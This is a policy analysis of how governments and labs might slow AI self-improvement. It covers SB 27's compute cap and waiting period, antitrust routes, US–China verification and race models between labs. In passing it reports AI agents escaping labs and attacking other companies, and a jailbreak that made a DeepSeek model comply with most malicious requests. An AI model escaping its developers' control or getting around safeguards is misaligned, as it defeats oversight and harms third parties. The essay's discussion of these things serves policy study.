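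The federal government has a similar tool in the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government sponsorship and gives them a defense against antitrust suits if they follow the agreement's terms. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. For such an agreement, the president must find that there may be a direct threat to national defense, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose.

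This may be the fastest federal route, because Congress would not have to pass anything. But the government has mainly used the law to increase production, and nobody has tested whether it can protect an agreement to produce less. Such an agreement would also bind only the companies that joined, so Meta, which opposes a shared limit, could stay out and continue at full speed.

Felstead considers a new statute the cleanest solution. If the law orders every frontier developer to stop at a threshold, companies that stop are obeying the law rather than conspiring. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a city's rent ceilings in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), finding that the ceilings were not an agreement among landlords. Congress could also pass a narrower law that exempts safety agreements from antitrust law. Senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defense policy bill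 earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but Congress had not enacted one when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September.

### How the Trump administration has answered

Several of these routes depend on an administration that has shown little interest in a slowdown. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

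Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave a more specific reason for saying no. He said he is suspicious when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has also described the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In April, before the request, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had sounded a little more open. He was willing to consider "creative solutions" but still wanted to crack down on unlawful collaborations (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

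Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since a law that let the largest labs decide together how fast to improve could easily create a cartel. But this risk is a better argument against a private agreement than against a limit the government sets and enforces. If the administration refuses both an exemption and a law, each lab can slow down only on its own, which competition discourages.

Trump signed the White House Accord two weeks later, but it sets no limit on speed. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, says Trump resists a slowdown because of competition with China and his preference for minimal regulation. Writing before the Democrats won both houses in November, Garekar also thought a divided Congress was unlikely to act before a major incident. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged the result had made strong AI legislation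 much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

### What California's SB 27 would do

California legislators did not wait for Washington. On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would directly limit the pace of AI development inside the labs. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it along with two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, describe these main provisions:

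| Provision | What the bill says | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| Research compute cap | From April 1, 2027, a maximum share of compute for training, experiments and AI agents that do research | The share |
| Waiting period | From the same date, a time during which a new model may not help with frontier AI research | The length |
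| Reports | Published accounts of model capabilities, the division of compute, and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work | Nothing |
| State powers | From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services can limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety | The limits it would choose |
| Penalties | Court orders, and fines for each violation and each day of up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater | The percentage |

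During the waiting period, a lab could not use the model to automate research or use the model's output to materially improve frontier architectures or training methods.

The wait runs from the last change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every new version has to wait, so labs can't avoid the rule by upgrading their research model in many small steps. But if a lab finds a safety flaw on day 50 of a 60-day wait and retrains the model to fix it, the corrected version has to start the 60 days again, while the flawed version can be used for research ten days later. Regulators could avoid this by letting a lab make an approved safety fix without restarting the wait.

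SB 27's cap and wait are not conditional, because they would begin on a fixed date whether or not progress had sped up. The conditions apply to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally prepares the state for disasters. Before setting a limit, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter and that the bill is aimed at five labs. The legislature would in effect choose the kinds of limit, and the office would decide how strict they become.

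The April date is ambitious. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on January 4. Ordinary California laws take effect the following January at the earliest, so to start in April, the bill would have to pass as an urgency measure, which needs two-thirds of both houses. A new governor, who takes office in January, would also have to sign it.

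### Objections to SB 27

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. A lab could train a new model just below that limit and use it for research immediately, without the wait that applies to its larger models.

How much this matters depends on the length of the wait. If a lab's best model took 5 × 10^25 operations, a new model at the line would use a fifth as much compute. At Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, better methods would make up the difference in about eleven months, so a new model at the line would then be as good as the lab's older, larger one. If methods improve sixfold every six months, or 36-fold a year, this would take about five months.

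A wait of 60 to 90 days would then still be mostly effective, because a three-month-old large model would be better than anything the lab could train under the exemption's threshold. A nine-month wait might have little more effect than a five-month one. Lifland and colleagues think the exemption could already undo a wait of several months. They may be right, especially if a lab can train the small model on a larger one's output, but progress would have to be faster than Epoch's average. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Since the bill covers only companies that spend over $1 billion on frontier research, removing the exemption would not burden startups.

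The $1 billion test has a similar gap, because it counts only spending on research on models above 10^25 operations. If a lab spent $5 billion on research but only $900 million of it on models above that size, neither the cap nor the wait would apply.

Independent checks of the reports would not begin until October 1, 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then, the state would have no power to audit the labs and would rely on their own figures and on whistleblowers. Lifland and his co-authors expect full automation of AI research in 2027, so on their forecast the checks would begin after the period when the cap matters most.

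Developers could easily skew those figures, because the bill counts the operations that chips perform but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. If a lab used 5,000 chips for research at the higher precision and 5,000 identical chips to serve customers at the lower one, half its chips would be doing research, but research would make up only about a third of its raw operations. A standard method for all developers would fix this.

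A lab could also get its research done elsewhere. SB 27 lets it sell access to a new model during the wait, and a startup too small for the law to cover could use the model for AI research straight away. The startup's work would not count toward the lab's cap either. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would reach the lab. The restriction on using a model's output might prevent some of this, but ideas are much harder to trace than chips. The law could count research that a lab pays for as the lab's own, though that would not cover a discovery that the startup published.

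Whether the fines would deter a lab depends on the percentage left blank. If the maximum were $1 million a day, a lab that ignored a 60-day wait would pay at most $60 million for a single violation, far less than the $800 million needed to deter the breach in the earlier example. If the legislature chose 0.1% of revenue and the lab earned $50 billion a year, the maximum would be $50 million a day, or $3 billion over 60 days, which would deter the breach if a judge were willing to impose it.

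The opposite worry is that the state would do too much, or do it badly. The bill would give an emergency agency decisions that the best technical evaluators find difficult, and would let it restrict research by some of the state's largest companies. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects "some very good objections" to the key provisions. A year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared officials would apply it poorly or too aggressively. He supports it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement in ten years could agree with him on everything else and still oppose the bill.

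### The other bills

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the same day as SB 27. It builds on SB 53, the state's existing frontier AI law, and focuses on safety checks rather than speed. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Under AB 1, labs would have to report such an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally.

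The strongest requirements would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, a tenth of SB 27's threshold. The state would assign embedded evaluators to these companies, so labs could not choose their own. Emergency officials could also order a lab to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

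The two bills would work well together. AB 1 would put inspectors inside the labs, which could provide the early verification that SB 27 lacks, and SB 27 has the limits missing from AB 1, which doesn't restrict how fast a lab can go. If both passed, the legislature could have AB 1's evaluators check SB 27's compute reports long before October 2028. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form and considers SB 27 much more aggressive.

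SB 11, also from December 7, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced that day, with emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 27 would let a lab keep using its older models to improve its newer ones, which a moratorium on self-improvement might forbid.

Federal proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to a law that could block California's. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development in the meantime, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement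 was a priority for the next Congress.

| Proposal | Main effect on the pace of AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27 (California) | Caps research compute and delays research use of new models | Introduced December 7 |
| AB 1 (California) | Allows emergency orders to suspend a model, but sets no regular limit | Introduced December 7 |
| SB 11 (California) | Moratorium | Introduced December 7 |
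| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal) | Pauses advanced development and bans superintelligence | Introduced in September, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Requires audits and incident reports, with power to stop risky deployments | Introduced in July, not passed |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Blocks state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, not introduced |

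### Whether Washington could override California

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. For three years after becoming law, the bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would pre-empt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with parts of the California bills. If it became law in mid-2027, California could not enforce a compute cap until mid-2030.

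Supporters of pre-emption have a fair point about consistency. Ripon Advance reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. Two states could easily define research compute differently, and a lab might then comply with the law in one and break it in the other. This is a reason to replace state limits with a federal one, but the Great American AI Act would remove the state limits without replacing them unless Congress put a limit on speed into the same law. Amodei's proposal avoids this gap by making federal law a minimum in most areas.

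The administration can challenge a state law without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the department could argue that SB 27 places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. California won a similar dispute in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when the Supreme Court upheld its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which live in other states. SB 27 might be harder to defend because it would regulate how labs use their chips, including chips in other states, while the pork law applied to meat sold in California. Several of the companies have their headquarters in California, which helps the state's case.

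### What the European Union can already do

The European Union has a binding law with real powers, but it is not designed to control the speed of AI development. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in SB 27. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

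Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, order safety measures, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

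After a trigger, the Commission could use these powers to bar a company from selling its newest model in Europe until the company improved its safeguards. The company would lose customers, but the bar, like any block on release, would not restrict its research in the United States.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the recent escapes by the labs' agents, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission may soon test that argument. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month. If the exemption covers agents that break out of a lab and attack other companies, it almost certainly covers a lab that quietly uses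 its newest model to build a better one.

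## China and open-weight developers

American law cannot make a lab in Beijing slow down. The usual objection to a domestic limit is therefore that labs elsewhere would catch up and be less careful, making a catastrophe more likely even if every American lab became safer. How serious this objection is depends mostly on how far ahead the American labs are.

### How large the American lead is

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put the best US models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The gap may have narrowed since. By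 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI was reported to be quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Zimmermann, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, 2026). But outsiders can only compare models they can use, and US labs have stronger ones in house. Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones by about half a year's progress.

The US lead in computing power is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one, while *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's December analysis of US technology controls, starts from about six to one. Parrack concludes that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, because compute matters more than a few months of research and will matter even more as AI does more of the research.

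Gan's assumption that the pace of research varies with the square root of compute gives a rough test of this. With nine times China's compute, the United States would move three times as fast. A cap that cut research from 64% to 15% of American compute would reduce that to about 1.45 times, so the United States would still be pulling ahead. But Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips when the United States can't. If five US labs split the American compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a pooled Chinese project. The cap would then reduce each lab's pace from 1.34 times the Chinese project's to 0.65 times.

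Another reason for doubt is that a large advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of only months, and copying a discovery takes much less compute than making it.

### How many months a limit would use up

The simplest estimate is the lead minus the delay that a limit causes. The table uses the two forecasts of that delay given earlier, about four months for a repeated 60-day wait and about a year for a 15% cap on research compute. The longer leads in the table are the range that Anthropic thinks the United States could reach by tightening its controls.

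| Lead at the start | After a 60-day wait | After a 15% research compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| 12 months | 8 months ahead | Level |
| 24 months | 20 months ahead | 12 months ahead |

This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that Chinese labs keep going at full speed. But they learn a lot from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too. If a cap delayed US labs by twelve months and Chinese labs by five, the US lead would shrink by seven months.

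Given these figures, the first step of the objection is weak against the wait Amodei wants but strong against a year's delay. A conditional law could reduce the danger by requiring the agency to loosen the limit if foreign models came within, say, three months of American ones. The agency would need good information about labs that do not admit its inspectors, and IFP wants US intelligence agencies to collect more of this information.

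### Export controls and stolen models

Amodei would rather lengthen the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. Anthropic also wants to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. The company accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It thinks closing all these routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, the United States could slow down for most of a year and still be ahead, which is why Amodei pairs pacing with tighter controls.

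The export controls have gaps. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' rental of American computing power in overseas data centers and added license requirements for five countries where chips are often diverted. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of protecting loopholes while claiming to want to win the AI race.

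Huang opposes tighter controls. In Rhodium's summary, he and others who share his view treat self-improving AI as another step in the normal course of development. They think that controls push China to make its own chips, whereas sales keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium's projections of the US advantage in compute make it possible to check how much this argument could achieve:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
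|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is entirely right that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and looser ones keep it slow, the advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Until then, strict enforcement gives the larger lead, and many people who want a limit expect to need it before 2030. His argument is therefore better as a long-term case about trade than as a reply to Amodei.

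Theft could wipe out the lead much faster than smuggling, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. With a waiting period, a thief could use a stolen model for AI research from the first day, while the lab that built it had to wait until the sixtieth. Distillation creates a milder version of this problem if the lab sells access during the wait. Export controls limit the damage, since a thief still needs chips to run many copies of the model. IFP wants the government to set security standards for weights and test them in a government facility. Without such protection, a slowdown could help the country that is better at espionage.

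### Whether a rival would be less careful

Anthropic gives some evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

This is decent evidence about misuse, although it comes from a competitor and the DeepSeek model is old. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, since the best-known failure of that kind happened at OpenAI. Anthropic also argues that a close race would make labs in both countries release models faster and with less testing. A limit that narrowed American labs' lead could therefore make them less careful too.

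Whether a limit reduces the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how likely it is to let a Chinese lab get ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first lab to build a sufficiently powerful model decides the outcome. Without a limit, an American lab is first and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. With a limit, extra safety work reduces that chance to 12%, but a Chinese lab with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe might be first, with probability *q*. The total risk is then 12% × (1 − *q*) + 40% × *q*, which is higher than 20% only if *q* is above about 29%.

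If the Chinese lab's chance were also 20%, the limit would reduce the total risk for any *q* below 100%. But if the American lab used the time badly and cut its chance only to 18%, the limit would be harmful at a *q* of just over 9%. So a limit raises total risk only if being overtaken is fairly likely, not just possible, the rival really is more dangerous, and the extra time brings little benefit.

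Amodei also worries that an authoritarian state would deliberately use powerful AI for repression or military advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. These are fair questions about a lead of a few months. They have less force if AI can rapidly improve itself, because a small lead might then grow into a large one. But Bauschard points out that in that case it is not obvious that the leading country would control its AI.

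### What the two governments would have to agree on

An agreement with China would make the subtraction in the earlier table unnecessary, since both countries would slow down. They would first need a common measure, and the choice would affect which country leads. The United States would keep its lead if both agreed to advance at the same rate, but China would catch up if both agreed to stop at the same level.

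In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's AI progress through trade to get a mutual deal. This does not fit easily with Amodei's plan. Trade controls are useful in bargaining only if the United States might relax them, but relaxing them would shorten the lead he wants to protect. Anthropic thinks safety talks will go best when the American lead is large. China's commerce ministry has already rejected Amodei's September proposal.

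Both sides would also have to check compliance without giving away secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for all large-scale AI computing. Each country would declare what its large clusters are doing, and the other would check that permitted work accounted for all of that computing. This is less intrusive than tracking algorithms, but it has to be very thorough. If a country had a million chips and 1% were unaccounted for, those 10,000 would still be enough for a large training run.

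Inspectors could work inside data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments build AI data centers away from military sites to reduce the risk to other secrets. Cryptography could let a lab commit to a record of its work without revealing it. An AI system might one day read the confidential records and report only whether they showed a breach, but no such system exists yet, and both countries would have to trust it. The paper predicts that simpler methods will be critical for an agreement in the near future.

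A waiting period would be harder to verify than a limit on training, because inspectors would have to track every running copy of a model. The most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few secure, monitored locations, which would require much better security than labs have needed so far.

Disagreement over inspections has limited a treaty before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were divided over how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should include. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered three. That summer, the two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. An AI agreement might similarly have to begin with very large training runs and leave research inside the labs for later.

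Finally, each side would need a response to cheating. The mildest would free the other country from the limit, which works only if that country learns of the breach before the cheater has gained too much. With a six-month lead, the United States could probably tolerate a four-month delay in detecting a Chinese breach. China, starting from behind, would have no such margin and would want faster detection or a stronger penalty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could still work with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would need enough confidence that the other was also under restraint, but they would not need to trust each other.

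### What the autumn talks produced

The US and Chinese governments met twice in the autumn of 2026 and agreed to none of this. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They planned to continue a dialogue on AI and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, but the US trade representative said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

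Trump and Xi were friendly at their November meeting in Shenzhen but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

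Neither meeting limited the speed of AI development, but an incident channel is still useful because a shared trigger based on incidents would need one. It also lets officials practice sharing embarrassing information before they have to rely on it. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay.

### A much stricter treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that goes much further than pacing. It would halt progress toward superintelligence until it could be made safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council, and other countries would join.

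| | Amodei's plan | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Slower progress | A halt |
| Training | Allowed, if safeguards keep up | Banned above 10^24 operations, and by approval only from 10^22 |
| Chips | Keep advanced ones out of China | Locate and monitor them in every member country |
| Research on better algorithms | Continues, with less help from new models | Banned where it advances toward superintelligence |
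| American lead | Keep it | Give it up |

The ban on training would begin at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the 10^25 in California's bill. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At about 10^15 operations a second each, 16 of these chips would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24. But they would pass 10^22 in about a week, so small groups could still do some training that was supposed to need approval. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt its AI development.

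The treaty would be easier to verify than a pacing deal, because it is easier to check that nobody is doing large-scale training than to check that everybody is doing it slowly. It would also avoid arguments over the size of each side's lead. The proposal accepts major downsides, including lost benefits from AI, leaks through inspections and some added risk of authoritarian control, and it acknowledges that the political will does not exist. A government that thinks extinction is very unlikely would have little reason to accept those downsides, but it might accept a modest waiting period.

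### Whether preparation is worthwhile without a deal

*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June, gives five reasons to doubt that AI arms control can work. Anthropic had conceded four of them: earlier agreements took decades to build, and there may be only a few years to build this one; training runs are easier to hide than missile silos; verification has to cover every serious developer in the world; and chipmakers have to cooperate. The fifth is that China is unlikely to take part. Goldstein notes that Anthropic's report on self-improving AI never mentions China, and he suspects that the country's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to blunt the American advantage.

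The autumn talks did little to answer that last doubt, since an incident channel requires almost no sacrifice from China. But Goldstein still favors trying. In the July statement, Dean Ball and the other signatories asked only for the tools, and IFP makes the fullest case for building them while agreement is uncertain. It favors measures that would be useful even if automated research proved harmless. Better protection for weights helps against ordinary espionage, and methods for monitoring foreign computing power from outside would work without China's consent.

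This convincingly answers the claim that preparation is pointless, especially because a shortage of time is a reason to start early, but it does not show that a deal is likely. Preparing could also do harm if officials relied on an agreement that was never reached and neglected what they could do alone.

### Models that anyone can download

An agreement between governments would not by itself deal with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot take back a model once they publish it, and users can remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models come from Chinese labs and are some months behind the leading American models.

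This gap roughly determines how long some limits can remain useful. If a law makes a lab wait nine months before using its own new model for research, and an equally good open-weight model appears after six, the lab can use that model for the last three months unless the law also covers other developers' models. A 60-day wait would end before the open-weight model appeared. A block on release likewise gives hospitals, banks and software companies only about six months to prepare before criminals can get a comparable model elsewhere.

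A limit on large developers would still do more to prevent runaway self-improvement than misuse. One person with a downloaded model can attempt a cyberattack, but repeating a frontier lab's research takes an enormous number of chips, and governments can regulate most of the companies that own them. Publishing a model may therefore make it pointless to block that model's release, but a cap on research compute would still be useful.

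Huang sees open models as an advantage. In his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said they are important to America's freedom to innovate and can help researchers examine and improve AI, "including its safety and security". He also wants the world's AI to run on American technology. Parekh says Huang and Amodei have been on opposite sides over China and open-source AI all year.

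Huang is right that open weights help research. A university can study the inside of an open-weight model without permission, while METR needed a special arrangement to study Anthropic's. That is a good reason not to restrict most open models, but a weaker reason to publish the world's most capable model the day it is finished. A lab could give researchers secure access first and publish the weights later, once defenders had caught up.

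The problem may also shrink without any new law. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs seem to be moving away from openly releasing their best models. That would make dangerous models harder for criminals to get, but American officials would also know less about how far behind China is.

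## How a shared limit changes competition between labs

A lab can train ever stronger models while asking the government to slow everyone down without contradicting itself, though it may look hypocritical. A game between two labs illustrates this. Each lab chooses to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for a lab.

| | B slows | B races |
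|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Axios compared the labs' situation to this problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma. A lab in this position has good reason to ask for a rule that limits both labs and to keep racing until there is one.

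Amodei gives another reason for staying near the front, which is that a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry. Its good practices attract staff and sometimes customers, he argues, and competitors then copy them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that competitors also join the race to superintelligence, and that a lab can set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works from behind, though less powerfully. His argument is therefore a better reason for staying close to the front than for leading.

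Now suppose a law penalizes racing, and let *F* be the penalty multiplied by the chance that a lab has to pay it. A lone racer then gets 4 − *F*, and two racing labs get 2 − *F* each.

| Expected penalty | Best choice if the other lab slows | Best choice if the other lab races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* below 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| *F* between 1 and 2 | Slow | Race | Both slow, or both race |
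| *F* above 2 | Slow | Slow | Both slow |

In the middle range, whether a lab slows depends on how much it trusts the other to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from slowing and 2 + 2*p* − *F* from racing, so it slows only if *p* is above 2 − *F*. A has to be more than 50% sure that B will slow if *F* is 1.5, and more than 80% sure if *F* is 1.2. In this range, a false rumor that one lab is cheating could start a race under a law that had been working well. Once *F* is above 2, such rumors no longer matter. Better detection can raise *F* that far without a larger fine.

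*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

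Without a shared limit, the labs race and put half their compute into capability research. Rapid progress then lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, the same results as in Gan's single-lab model when the lab goes at full speed. The common rule that would be most profitable for the labs extends the period of rapid progress to 69 months and reduces the probability of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule can delay the labs by at most a year, the probability is 47%.

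These figures are illustrative, since Gan set the value of a head start so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race. But it shows that companies thinking only of their own profits could want a much slower pace than any of them would choose alone.

A rule about safety alone would leave this incentive in place. When every lab in Gan's model must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord's audits will not slow the race. An increase to 75% is hard to believe, because it would leave no compute for customers, who help pay for the chips, but a smaller increase is plausible.

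### When assurance is enough

Suppose there is no penalty for racing, but a lab that races alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because it still risks a catastrophe that would ruin it too. If B races, A still does better by racing (2) than by slowing (0). But if B slows, A now does better by slowing (3) than by racing (2.5). Each lab would therefore race only if it feared that the other was about to.

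In that case, evidence that the other lab is slowing is enough to get a lab to slow, without the threat of a fine. Embedded evaluators could supply that evidence even if they could only report on a lab and not punish it. The evidence has to be strong, because with these numbers A slows only if it is more than 80% sure that B will.

Whether real labs need a penalty or only assurance depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

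Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's profits grow at 40% a year while it races and shrink at 20% a year while its rival races, and that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the risk of disaster is below 10% a year, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. Between 10% and 20%, both racing and slowing are stable, as they are under a moderate penalty. Above 20%, slowing together is still stable, but racing at every stage is not. The danger works like an expected penalty if the firms believe in it. Two equally selfish companies could therefore disagree about pacing because one puts the annual risk at 5% and the other at 30%. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so a firm that also cared about harm to other people would slow down at a lower risk.

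The reward for racing also depends on how reliably the faster developer wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, but the point applies to companies too. In its main version, a country that races while the other holds back multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/*σ*), where *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is. If the two are evenly matched, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% when *σ* is 0.1, but only to 57% when *σ* is 0.5. A lab therefore gives up much less by slowing if it doubts that a short lead will decide who wins.

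### Whether rivals should know where they stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when competitors can get ahead by being less careful. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 70% and causes a disaster with probability 30%.

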